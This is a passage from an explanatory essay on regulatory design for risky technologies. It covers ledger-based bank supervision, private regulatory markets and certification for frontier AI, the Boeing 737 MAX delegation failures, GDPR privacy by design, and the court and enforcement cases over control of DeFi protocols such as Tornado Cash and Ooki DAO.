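The bank still has to hold the capital, but it no longer has to pay to gather, check and send the data, a cost that burdens small firms most. The supervisor also gets more complete information. When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, the world's largest financial institutions could not work out how much they stood to lose across its many subsidiaries.

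All this depends on an accurate ledger, which storing copies on many computers does not guarantee. A trader who has lost money on a contract might bribe the people who verify new entries to rewrite the record. Auer's proposal therefore requires verifiers to put up money, which they lose if the market later drops a block of entries they approved. The supervisor can trust the ledger once bribing the verifiers would cost more than anyone could gain by rewriting the record.

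He turned this into a formula. Let N be the number of contracts in the newest block, c the most that one side can lose on a contract, and β the share of contracts still unsettled one step later. By erasing the block, all the losers together could gain at most βNc. If v verifiers approved the block, and each would forfeit a stake s and a fee f, the bribe has to exceed v(s + f). The block is safe if

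βNc ≤ v(s + f).

Suppose a block holds 1,000 contracts, 900 are still unsettled, and nobody can lose more than $10,000 on any of them. The losers could then gain up to $9 million, so the verifiers must stand to lose at least that much.

Using the ledger for supervision makes cheating more attractive. In Auer's example, the capital rule makes a firm cover a loss by raising share capital at 6% when it could have borrowed at 2%. Hiding a $10,000 loss from the supervisor would save it about another $400. Over the whole block, the verifiers would now need about $9.36 million at stake. The supervisor can order them to put up the extra money, or it can wait. Contracts settle over time while the verifiers' stakes stay locked up, so older blocks have more protection than they need. If the supervisor acts only on older blocks, the stakes don't have to be larger, and the delay matters little because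 today's reports also arrive late.

The formula's reliability depends on how well it estimates what a cheat could gain. Auer counts losses on the ledger's own contracts and savings from deceiving the supervisor. A trader who had bet elsewhere on the market's collapse might gain far more. The ledger would not show that bet, nor would it show a bank's business in other markets, which managers would still have to report.

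Auer's scheme offers little to developers who want to escape regulation altogether. He had in mind a "permissioned" ledger, on which some authority tied to the legal system decides who may trade, and most DeFi has no such authority. He also thought supervisors would need considerable technical knowledge. The Bank of Lithuania and the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston have experimented with the idea.

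### Licensed private regulators

The NRC could find the weak point in NuScale's method because it employed people who understood reactors. Few governments have enough people who understand frontier AI as well as the companies do. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private firms to do much of the oversight. Anthropic would be among the companies regulated. Hadfield and Clark set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in a longer article, *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

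In their scheme, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators, each with its own way of achieving that outcome, and every developer must hire one. That regulator can set requirements, run tests, monitor the developer's systems and collect fines. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

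Developers could switch between regulators, so the regulators would compete on price and convenience. They are not supposed to compete on leniency, because each must achieve the outcome the government sets to keep its licence. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit will draw engineers and investors into inventing better tests, which they doubt civil servants would do. They would leave the choice of goals to elected governments, since they think industry bodies should not decide questions such as what counts as a fair hiring system.

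Their most detailed example is biological weapons. Companies that specialise in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) would apply for licences. A government panel of experts would assess whether a company's tests justify high confidence that terrorists could not use a model to help make certain toxins. The panel would start with its own judgement of what "high confidence" means and add more precise requirements as it learned.

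Policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) turned the idea into a voluntary exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. AI developers could choose to seek certification from a licensed private body, which would audit them every year. In return, certified developers could not be sued for harm that customers caused by misusing their models, an exchange that the California bill SB 813 also proposed. A developer would lose this protection if it broke the body's standards or behaved recklessly or deceitfully.

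Ball also considers developers who shop around for the most lenient certifier. If the government revoked a certifier's licence, every company that certifier had approved would lose its protection from lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong. This would give careful companies a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But it could also make officials reluctant to revoke a licence, because they would be exposing several of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits at once. Ball calls the power "a blunt instrument" and wants officials to reserve it for serious misconduct.

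Hadfield and Clark discuss two cases in which private oversight failed. Credit rating agencies, which the law shielded from liability and no government body formally supervised, gave good ratings to the securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. The Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own work before two 737 MAX airliners crashed, and government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the agency's oversight was inadequate. Private regulators reduce the expertise a government needs, but someone in government still has to be able to tell a good regulator from a bad one. If frontier AI had only two or three developers, there would also be too few customers to keep several regulators in competition.

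### Fields without a number

The main objection to granting lighter oversight in return for proof of safety is that few fields have agreed measures and limits of harm, as nuclear power does. NuScale could make its case in rem, a unit of radiation dose, because scientists had spent decades relating doses to injuries and the NRC had settled on tolerable doses long before the company applied. There is no agreed unit for how much an AI model helps a would-be poisoner, and no agreed limit on that help.

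Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Catastrophic Liability*, and think that AI developers can borrow the safety case from nuclear power and other dangerous industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper concedes that the sources and likelihood of a catastrophe can seem less clear for AI than in those industries. Deliberate misuse makes the estimates even harder because, unlike an earthquake, someone trying to misuse a model looks for its weak points. The success rate of past attacks is therefore a poor guide to the next one.

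Regulators can always set a numerical target, but it may measure the wrong thing. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard that requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. An inspector can check this easily, but the standard measures refusals, not harm. A chatbot could pass while fully answering the most dangerous question in the first set.

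A good measure also isn't enough if the regulator would rather not know the result. Japan had nuclear engineers, dose limits and a regulator before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found Japan's system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious problems persisted while everyone followed the formal procedures. The NRC's staff could have overlooked NuScale's earthquake threshold in the same way.

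Supporters can reply that they already hold that a missing measure is a reason to refuse relief. Oklo could not complete its argument and did not get its licence. A developer who cannot say what failure would look like stays under the ordinary rules, and one who can measure only part of the danger gets relief only for that part. Nuclear regulators also started without good numbers. The advisory committee notes that in 1978 little information was available about how severe accidents unfold. The government chose a wide zone for every large plant and considered smaller ones only after decades of research. AI regulators could also begin with cautious rules and relax them as the science improves.

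This seems right, but it assumes that there are ordinary rules to fall back on. NuScale spent years on its proof because it would otherwise have had to accept a ten-mile emergency planning zone. SEC staff could attach conditions to their relief for trading apps because the providers otherwise risked having to register as brokers. An AI developer in the United States faces few comparable rules, so it has little to gain from proving that its safeguards work. Ball's proposal gets around this by letting developers earn relief from the threat of lawsuits instead. A legislature that wanted stronger proof would probably have to pass a stricter rule first.

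## The case that safeguards are what overseers should inspect

NuScale offered its regulator proof and asked for a lighter rule in return. Some scholars and campaigners would refuse that trade. They think the developer of a risky product must build good safeguards and let outsiders check them every year, just as a restaurant with a clean kitchen must still admit the health inspector.

People who want overseers to inspect safeguards may still think the safeguards work. They worry about who tests them. A developer usually knows its product best, so it decides what to test and reports the results. But even an honest engineer mostly tests for the failures she has thought of, and a company can leave out an awkward result without lying. A regulator who reads only the company's summary cannot tell what is missing.

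Safeguards also cost money every year, while the accidents they prevent are rare. A manager who cuts the testing budget after several years without an accident can point to the savings, and nobody will see the added risk. So a safeguard that satisfied an inspector at launch may be much weaker five years later.

Finally, much of the harm falls on outsiders, such as passengers or people whose records a company holds. A company deciding how much to spend on safety considers its own losses first. Lawsuits make it consider other people's losses too, but only up to the amount it can pay, and compensation can't undo a death. So even a competent company may spend too little on safety.

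### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best example for all three arguments. In 2011 Boeing decided to fit larger engines to its 737 to compete with a new Airbus. The engines had to sit further forward and higher, which could push the nose up too far in some manoeuvres and make the plane lose lift and stall. Boeing therefore added a built-in safeguard called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). This software moved part of the tail to push the nose back down, without any command from the pilots.

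The MCAS software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle of the oncoming air. In October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. The plane crashed into the Java Sea. The following March, an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed after a similar failure. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board, and the worldwide grounding that followed lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area.

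The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but the law lets the agency delegate much of the work. Boeing employees known as authorized representatives check designs against the FAA's rules and approve them on its behalf. They were supposed to handle routine, low-risk items so that the FAA's own engineers could concentrate on anything new or critical to safety.

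The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of what happened instead. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the plane's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA had at first kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated one to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017.

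Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its harshest judgements therefore deserve some caution, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and test records.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

Boeing did not hide the existence of MCAS from the FAA. It named the software in documents over several years and sometimes described it as new. Boeing also says that FAA staff saw the final version working during test flights. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the agency lacked several important facts:

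- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing never gave the FAA this result, and no rule required it to.
- In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system called Speed Trim. The minutes warned that calling it new might mean "greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative approved the plan.
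- In 2016 an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation, both of which later contributed to the crashes, but did not tell the FAA.
- On 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS work at lower speeds and move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and investigators could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did.

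The missing simulator result is an example of a developer choosing what to report. Boeing could follow the rules and still not tell its regulator about the most worrying test it had run. The authorized representatives were meant to prevent this, but in a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing also faced plenty of commercial pressure. It wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which airlines find expensive. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 the company cut 2,000 hours from one part of its electronics testing. Yet Boeing's engineers had already built a more cautious MCAS for an Air Force tanker, with three protections that the original 737 MAX lacked. The tanker's version used at least two sensors, moved the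 tail only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

This case counts against Huang's argument that market forces already keep companies careful. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to avoid a crash, since the grounding that followed cost it roughly $20 billion. But it was working to a close, certain deadline when a crash was only a possibility.

### What the inquiries found

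The inquiries mostly agreed that the FAA had not understood MCAS. In February 2021, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that limits in the process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash.

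An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, had gone further in 2019. It found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that did not talk to one another. The panel believed that if the agency's engineers had known the details, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on how MCAS used the tail, and that this paper would probably have exposed the danger. The certification process produced 88 such papers on the MAX, none specifically about MCAS. The panel was judging what other regulators would have done, but its conclusion is plausible because the fault was not subtle. One of Boeing's own representatives had asked about single-sensor failures in 2015.

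However, the inquiries also found problems that more inspection alone would not fix. The House committee's staff described FAA managers overruling their own experts in Boeing's favour, on the rudder cables of the MAX and on lightning protection for another airliner, the 787. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions. This happened while the agency was recertifying the MAX, after two crashes had drawn worldwide attention to the plane.

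### What Congress changed

Congress kept delegation but put more controls on it. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can alter a plane's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each company employee who does delegated work on airliners and give those employees advisers inside the agency. Before it delegates approval of a critical system, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Supervisors who interfere with delegated staff face civil penalties.

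This is close to Braithwaite's scheme for company inspectors, but it is unclear whether it is enough. Two months after the Act passed, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General said it was "not clear" that the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems in Boeing's delegated unit. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quotes the office as writing that "much work remains". The FAA accepted all 14 of the office's recommendations.

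Congress then relaxed one of its own requirements. The 2020 Act required a modern cockpit alert system on any airliner certified after December 2022. The FAA had earlier excused the MAX from such a system, partly because of the expense. As the deadline approached, Congress exempted two MAX models still awaiting certification, in return for other safety improvements. The compromise may have been reasonable, but it suggests that legislators feel commercial pressure too.

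### Fifty years of delegation

Delegation has a good record apart from the MAX. The FAA has relied on it for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries also delegate because manufacturers' engineers know their products best. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. Between 2010 and 2018, US airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights. After the MAX crashes, a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary recommended keeping delegation and improving it.

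That record also reflects good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, so delegation explains only part of it. A long run of safe aircraft is also weak evidence about a new piece of software. The House committee's staff thought success had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. But the record is a strong argument against having government engineers repeat every test. In a more sensible version of the position, the regulator should decide which work to delegate, see the unfavorable results, and be able to take the work back.

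The FAA used that last power in 2019, when it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX planes. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of them, with Boeing and the agency alternating weeks.

### Privacy by design as a legal duty

European privacy law shows how a legislature can require a safeguard without giving anything in return. Article 25 of the GDPR makes Cavoukian's privacy by design an obligation. An organisation that decides how to use personal data must build in "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to protect people, when designing the system and while running it. It may consider the cost, the available technology and the risk. By default, it may use only the data it needs for each purpose, and it may not open someone's data to an unlimited audience unless that person takes some action. A social network therefore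 can't make new profiles public by default.

National regulators can demand documents, carry out audits and enter premises to check whether a firm complies. For breaches of Article 25, they can fine it up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A firm may use an approved certificate to help show that it complies, but under Article 42 the certificate does not reduce the firm's responsibility or the regulator's powers. A firm that does not have to send breach notices because it encrypted its data must still comply with Article 25.

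Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €265 million under Article 25 in November 2022. Outsiders had fed phone numbers into Facebook's tools for finding friends and collected the matching profiles, and data on about 533 million users later appeared online. The tools worked much as Meta had built them, so nobody had to break in. The regulator could punish the design, but only years after the outsiders had taken the data. Firms also have to guess to some extent what Article 25 requires, because it calls for "appropriate" measures, and that word has no exact meaning until a regulator or court applies it.

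### Safeguards in the code, and people behind it

Fletcher, Martinez and Schwarcz want a similar duty for crypto. The main example in *Regulating DeFi Platforms* is Forsage, which advertised itself as a decentralised investment platform. US prosecutors charged its founders with running a $340 million Ponzi scheme, in which smart contracts paid earlier investors with later investors' money. More than 80% of investors lost money. The code was public, so in principle anyone could have found the fraud by reading it. But few investors can read such code, and no broker or exchange had a duty to check it for them.

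The paper recommends building safeguards, including circuit breakers, into the code. Many lending platforms automatically sell a borrower's collateral when its price falls. A circuit breaker would pause those sales if the price data looked wrong or if too many sales at once threatened to start a crash. Platforms would also publish a list of their main contracts and a log of changes, so that a regulator could see what code was running.

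The three scholars call built-in compliance "necessary but not sufficient" and also want people to be held accountable. Anyone with practical control over a platform would have to register, whether they ran its website or could change its contracts. An unregistered lender could not enforce its loans in court. That penalty may be weaker than it sounds, because a smart contract can seize collateral without a court. Borrowers might still sue to get it back.

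Their best argument for naming people is the case of Exodus, which made a wallet that never held its customers' assets and so would have done well on the Solana Policy Institute's test of custody. But the US Treasury found that Exodus's support staff had helped users in sanctioned countries get around geographic blocks. A safeguard in the wallet could not control what employees told customers, and Exodus settled the case in December 2025.

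The plan would be hard to carry out. The scholars concede that regulators have few people who can read smart contracts, and that monitoring might not have caught Forsage. A circuit breaker also gives someone the power to stop trades, which that person could abuse. The scholars respond that few platforms are as decentralised as they claim, and that if someone already has that kind of power, the public is better off knowing who it is.

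### No immunity for compliance

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, applied the same position to AI in August 2026. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* starts from the problem that developers can rewrite their own safety commitments whenever they like. Under the plan, each large developer would still write a frontier safety framework, but the federal government would set minimum standards for it. Later standards could change the technical requirements but could not lower the level of safety.

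Government examiners would check both whether the developer was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. A company can follow a weak plan perfectly, as the MAX inquiries found. ARI would eventually let accredited private firms help check compliance, but never judge the framework itself. Even after private firms took over most examinations, the government would keep doing some itself so that its staff could still judge other people's work.

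Developers would pay for private examinations through a fund that the regulator controls, and the plan would cap how much of an examiner's revenue could come from one developer. In the final stage, each developer would choose one examiner for each type of risk, and the government would assign another. Any marked difference between their findings would prompt a review.

ARI disagrees most clearly with Ball over what a developer should get for passing an examination. ARI says no examination should ever create "immunity, safe harbor, or a presumption against liability". A family harmed by a model could still sue its developer, even if every examiner had approved it. This preserves developers' incentive to do more than the minimum and protects the public if the examiners make a mistake.

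Under the plan's one form of deemed compliance, a developer that meets a federal requirement would also satisfy a state requirement covering the same conduct, provided the federal one was at least as protective. Lehane's 2025 request to California sounds similar, but he wanted credit for signing an agreement, while ARI would give credit only for meeting a rule that a government examiner checks.

ARI also argues that its plan would help developers. It says the Trump administration already regularly blocks frontier model releases on unspecified criteria. Under the plan, companies would at least know from published standards what they had to do, and an emergency order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court.

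### Who captures the regulator?

David Sacks makes the best-known objection to rules like these. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of frightening the public to achieve regulatory capture, meaning bending regulation to serve a private interest. He also blamed the company for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. If an annual examination cost $5 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. The large developer might welcome the rule, even if it did nothing for safety, because it would get rid of competitors.

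ARI's plan gives a large developer another way to do this. If one company demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the regulator may require it of everyone in the next round. This is a good way to spread useful inventions, but a rich company could also promote an expensive measure because its rivals can't afford it.

The usual reply is to exempt small firms. ARI's plan would cover only developers that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ calculations. *Regulating DeFi Platforms* would let small platforms certify their own risk disclosures, with an outside audit perhaps every two years, while large ones would always need an audit. Sacks's objection largely fails against ARI's plan, because a start-up with $10 million in revenue would be far below the threshold.

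The argument has more force against a plan that tries to keep up with the technology. As training becomes more efficient, smaller developers may be able to build equally dangerous models below the threshold. ARI admits this and wants the regulator to review the threshold regularly. But if the regulator lowers it, smaller firms will have to pay for examinations, and if it does not, some dangerous models will go unexamined.

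The House committee's staff used the term "regulatory capture" for a different problem, the FAA's deference to Boeing. Exempting small firms doesn't address that problem and may worsen it, because the regulator then deals only with a few powerful companies whose knowledge it needs and whose success the politicians overseeing it may want. ARI proposes rotating examiners and restricting their moves into jobs at the companies they inspect. These measures should help, but they may not be enough, because the FAA managers who overruled their own engineers were still government employees.

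## Whether anyone still controls the system: crypto code before courts and legislators

The FAA at least knew which company to inspect. Developers of DeFi protocols (sets of smart contracts that work together) often tell regulators that no company is in control, because the code runs by itself and nobody can change it. If they are right, regulators have nobody to order to make a change. Courts and legislators have therefore had to decide what counts as control, and their answers have depended a good deal on which part of a system they examined.

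### Where control survives

The simplest way to keep control of a protocol is an administrator key. Depending on the code, whoever holds the key may be able to pause withdrawals, change fees or move deposits. Developers often split this power among several people, for example by requiring three out of five to sign. This protects customers if one key is stolen or one keyholder is dishonest, but the group still controls the protocol.

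Control is less obvious in upgradeable contracts. Nobody can normally edit code on a blockchain, so programmers who want to make changes later use two contracts. Customers deal with the first, whose address stays the same, and it looks up the rules in the second. Someone can point the first contract to a new set of rules, so a customer who read the code in January may be trading under different rules in February without noticing.

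Many projects give these powers to the holders of a voting token, who together are called a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). Each token usually carries one vote, so a rich investor can have more say than thousands of customers.

Suppose 10,000 people hold the 10 million voting tokens of a lending protocol. Three early investors own 800,000, 600,000 and 500,000 of them, or 19% in all. A proposal passes if it gets more yes votes than no votes, and most small holders never vote. If the owners of a tenth of the remaining tokens all vote no and the rest don't vote, the three investors can still pass a proposal by 1.9 million votes to 810,000. They could raise the fees they collect or install a contract that sends them the deposits. To stop them, the owners of nearly a quarter of the remaining tokens would have to vote no. Yet the developers could truthfully say that nobody holds more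 than 8% of the votes. Many protocols delay each change for a few days after the vote so that customers can withdraw their money first, but this only helps customers who notice the change in time.

Finally, most customers reach the contracts through a website whose owner can block visitors, hide a token or close the site. But the contracts keep running, and a skilled user can still call them directly or build another site, so the owner has only partial control.

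### How Tornado Cash gave up its keys

Tornado Cash is the best-known protocol whose developers gave up control of its main contracts. It is a mixer, a service that hides where crypto came from. As Judge Don Willett (2024) describes it in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a customer deposits a standard amount, such as 100 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), into a pool with other people's deposits and receives a secret code. Later the customer uses the code to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. Everyone can see the deposits and withdrawals, but if many people are using the pool, it is hard to tell which withdrawal matches which deposit.

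Some users had good reasons to hide their crypto transactions. Tyler Almeida used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the money to him. But the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation, used Tornado Cash to launder stolen crypto.

When the developers launched Tornado Cash in 2019, they could still change the pool contracts. They gave up that power in 2020 through a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants. Withdrawals rely on a cryptographic proof that the customer made one of the deposits, without revealing which. Setting up such proofs involves a secret number, and anyone who knew it could forge proofs and empty the pools. The participants therefore took turns, each adding a random number that they were supposed to destroy afterwards. A forger would need all of those numbers, so one honest participant was enough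 to keep the pools safe. The developers installed the result and then deleted their own permission to make changes, which made at least 20 contracts permanently unchangeable.

People still controlled other parts of the system. The developers created a DAO with a voting token called TORN, though most holders never registered their tokens to vote. They also added a list of relayers, outsiders who pay the network's fee for a withdrawal so the customer doesn't have to fund the new address from a traceable account. The contract that keeps this list can be changed, and it passes part of the relayers' fees to people who have locked up their TORN.

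An attack in May 2023 showed how much difference the ceremony had made. The attacker got the DAO to approve a proposal containing hidden code that gave them about 1.2 million votes, against roughly 700,000 genuine ones. The attacker could then do anything the DAO could do, including take the tokens voters had locked up, but could not touch the deposits in the pools.

### What the appeals court decided

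In August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US sanctions, blacklisted Tornado Cash. This barred Americans from dealing with its unchangeable pool contracts as well as its website. Almeida and five other users sued. They lost in the trial court but won in November 2024 before the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

The case depended on whether the pool contracts were "property". The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. Willett, writing for three judges, reasoned that property has to be something a person can own, and that owners can normally keep other people out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the pool contracts. They kept working throughout the sanctions, and North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money.

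The trial judge had compared the contracts to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone who puts in a coin. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner who can restock or unplug it. The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash earned money from its contracts, much as an inventor does from a patent. But the fees came from the changeable relayer list, not from the pools, and the Treasury had not shown that any foreigner received them.

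The ruling covers only contracts that nobody can change, which Willett repeatedly contrasted with contracts that somebody manages. The law firm BCLP points out in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* that many DAOs keep some control over their networks, in which case the court's reasoning would probably not help them. The court also left open whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the Treasury could sanction, and Congress can amend the statute that the court interpreted.

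The judges acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of leaving uncontrollable technology beyond the reach of sanctions, but thought Congress would have to fix the problem. The ceremony protected customers from the developers but did nothing for the people whose money Lazarus had stolen. Because of it, the developers could no longer shut Lazarus out of the pools.

### The Treasury backs down, on its own terms

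In March 2025 the Treasury asked the trial court to limit the judgment to the unchangeable contracts, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2025). Three days later it took Tornado Cash off the blacklist altogether, citing its "discretion". The same day, the U.S. Department of Justice told the court in its *Notice* (2025) that the case was moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide.

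The difference mattered because an agency that lifts a sanction by choice can more easily reimpose it. The users continued their case, and in April the trial judge ruled that the sanctions had been unlawful and barred the government from enforcing them, according to MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025). One of the developers, Roman Semenov, remained under separate sanctions relating to North Korea.

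### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Prosecutors in New York charged another of the developers, Roman Storm, with conspiring to launder money, break sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. His lawyers replied with a version of the "nobody can" argument. In a motion summarised by DLA Piper (2024), they said that customers had "total independent control" of their funds and that Tornado Cash charged nothing for sending them.

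Storm had some official support for this. In 2019 the Treasury's financial crimes unit wrote that "an anonymizing software provider is not a money transmitter", because it supplies a tool and does not move the money. According to Crowell's *Tornado Cash Charges Set Stage for Clash Over Control*, the crypto advocacy group Coin Center thought the facts alleged against Storm could fit that description. In Coin Center's view, making the contracts easier for people to use did not make him a transmitter.

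Prosecutors defined the system more broadly, describing Tornado Cash as one service made up of a website, an interface, the smart contracts and a network of relayers, according to cryptonewz (2024). On that view, the unchangeable pools were only one part of a business that Storm helped run.

Judge Katherine Polk Failla let the case go ahead in September 2024, calling it an overstatement to say that Storm was "being prosecuted merely for writing code" (quoted in Blockworks, *Judge denies motion to dismiss case against Tornado Cash founder*). She also held that the money-transmitting law does not require control. It was enough that a defendant had played some part in transferring the funds (Feder and Crawford, 2024, *Crypto Litigation and Enforcement*). This is a serious problem for anyone relying on the Solana Policy Institute's test of custody and control, since a developer could pass it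 and still be guilty.

Before the trial, prosecutors dropped the part of the charge about failing to register with the Treasury but kept the accusation that Storm had helped transmit money he knew came from crime. Steptoe's *DOJ Trims Charges in Tornado Cash Case* warned against taking the change to mean that prosecutors agreed with the industry about the law.

The evidence was therefore mostly about what Storm knew and did. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*), the founders paid for critical infrastructure, promoted the service and took out more than $12 million in profits. Storm continued after the FBI had publicly blamed Lazarus for stealing hundreds of millions of dollars that were passing through the mixer. The DeFi Education Fund notes in Semenov's defence that he had screened for the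 North Korean wallet on the website. This is evidence of good faith, but it also shows that the founders had some power to turn customers away, even if a determined hacker could bypass the website.

In August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. It could not agree on the laundering and sanctions charges. Storm asked Failla to set the verdict aside, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked her to schedule a second trial on the undecided charges.

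Storm's conviction is compatible with the appeals court's ruling because the jury had to decide what he had done with the parts of the system around the pool contracts, whereas Willett had to decide whether anyone could own the contracts themselves.

Two weeks after the verdict, the Justice Department made a partial concession to the industry. Matthew Galeotti, who was running its criminal division, said that prosecutors would not bring new charges of this type where software was "truly decentralized" and no third party had custody and control of users' assets. Control would then matter again, but only under a policy that a later administration could reverse.

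### Ooki DAO and the founders' explanation

The developers of bZx, a protocol for trading with borrowed money, first ran it through a company, bZeroX, and held the administrator keys. In August 2021 they passed control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. Before the transfer, one of the founders told the community that when regulators asked the developers to comply, there would be nothing they could do, because "we've given it all to the community".

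The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, quoted this remark in a September 2022 order against bZeroX and its founders. They had offered trades that only registered exchanges may offer, and had not checked who their customers were. They settled for $250,000. On the same day, the CFTC sued the DAO, which had continued to run the same platform.

Ooki's founders had transferred control to token holders, who could still vote to change the protocol, whereas nobody could vote to change Tornado Cash's pools. The transfer made customers safer from theft. In November 2021, a thief tricked a bZx developer into exposing keys to copies of the protocol on two blockchains and took about $55 million, but the Ethereum version, which the DAO already controlled, lost nothing. The transfer also made the law harder to enforce, as the founders had hoped.

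The CFTC's lawyers had trouble finding anyone to sue. They delivered the court papers through the website's help bot and posted them on the forum where members discussed proposals, and the court accepted this. Blockworks' *CFTC Legally Served Ooki DAO via Website Help Bot, Court Rules* counted about 1,200 addresses that held the token, but only 103 members of the DAO. The CFTC argued that people who voted with their tokens had formed an unincorporated association, a group the law can treat as one body even though it never registered as a company.

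One of the agency's commissioners, Summer Mersinger, dissented. She thought holding voters liable would discourage people from taking part in governance. Her worry seems fair, because a token holder who votes to add customer checks takes on more legal risk than one who ignores every proposal, even though the voter is doing what the regulator wants.

Ooki DAO never appeared in court, so in June 2023 Judge William Orrick entered a default judgment against it. He held that the DAO was a "person" under the law, fined it $643,542 and banned it from trading. He also ordered it, and any company that hosted its website or registered its domain name, to take the site down. Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person and Orders the Shutdown* (2023) reports that the handover from the company to the DAO counted in favour of these remedies. Ian McGinley, the CFTC's head of enforcement, said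 the founders had created the DAO "with an evasive purpose" (CFTC, 2023).

The judgment is a weaker precedent than McGinley's statement suggests, because nobody argued the DAO's side on the main question. It may also be hard to collect because, as Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* points out, the founders were the obvious people to pursue and had already settled. The order against the website was probably the most practical part, since hosting companies can be found and generally obey courts.

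### The decentralisation illusion

Bank for International Settlements economists Sirio Aramonte, Wenqian Huang and Andreas Schrimpf argued in *DeFi risks and the decentralisation illusion* (2021) that Ooki's position is typical.

Nobody can write a contract that covers everything that might happen, which is why companies have managers and boards to deal with surprises. Programmers have the same difficulty with code. For example, someone has to decide which new tokens a lending protocol will accept as collateral and what to do when a price feed breaks. Some economists have concluded that some central control is therefore inevitable.

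The economists also thought that power in these systems tends to concentrate in a few hands. Projects often give a large share of their tokens to founders and early investors. On many blockchains, the people who approve new entries earn rewards in proportion to the tokens they have put up, so large holders can keep their large shares. The economists thought this concentration could be useful because regulators have somebody to talk to when a small group governs a protocol.

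The industry replies that running software does not make anyone an intermediary. The DeFi Education Fund argues that if Tornado Cash's developers and its DAO disappeared tomorrow, anyone could still use the protocol. The protocol did keep running after the sanctions and the indictments, and the Fund argues that those actions would have stopped it if an organisation had been operating it.

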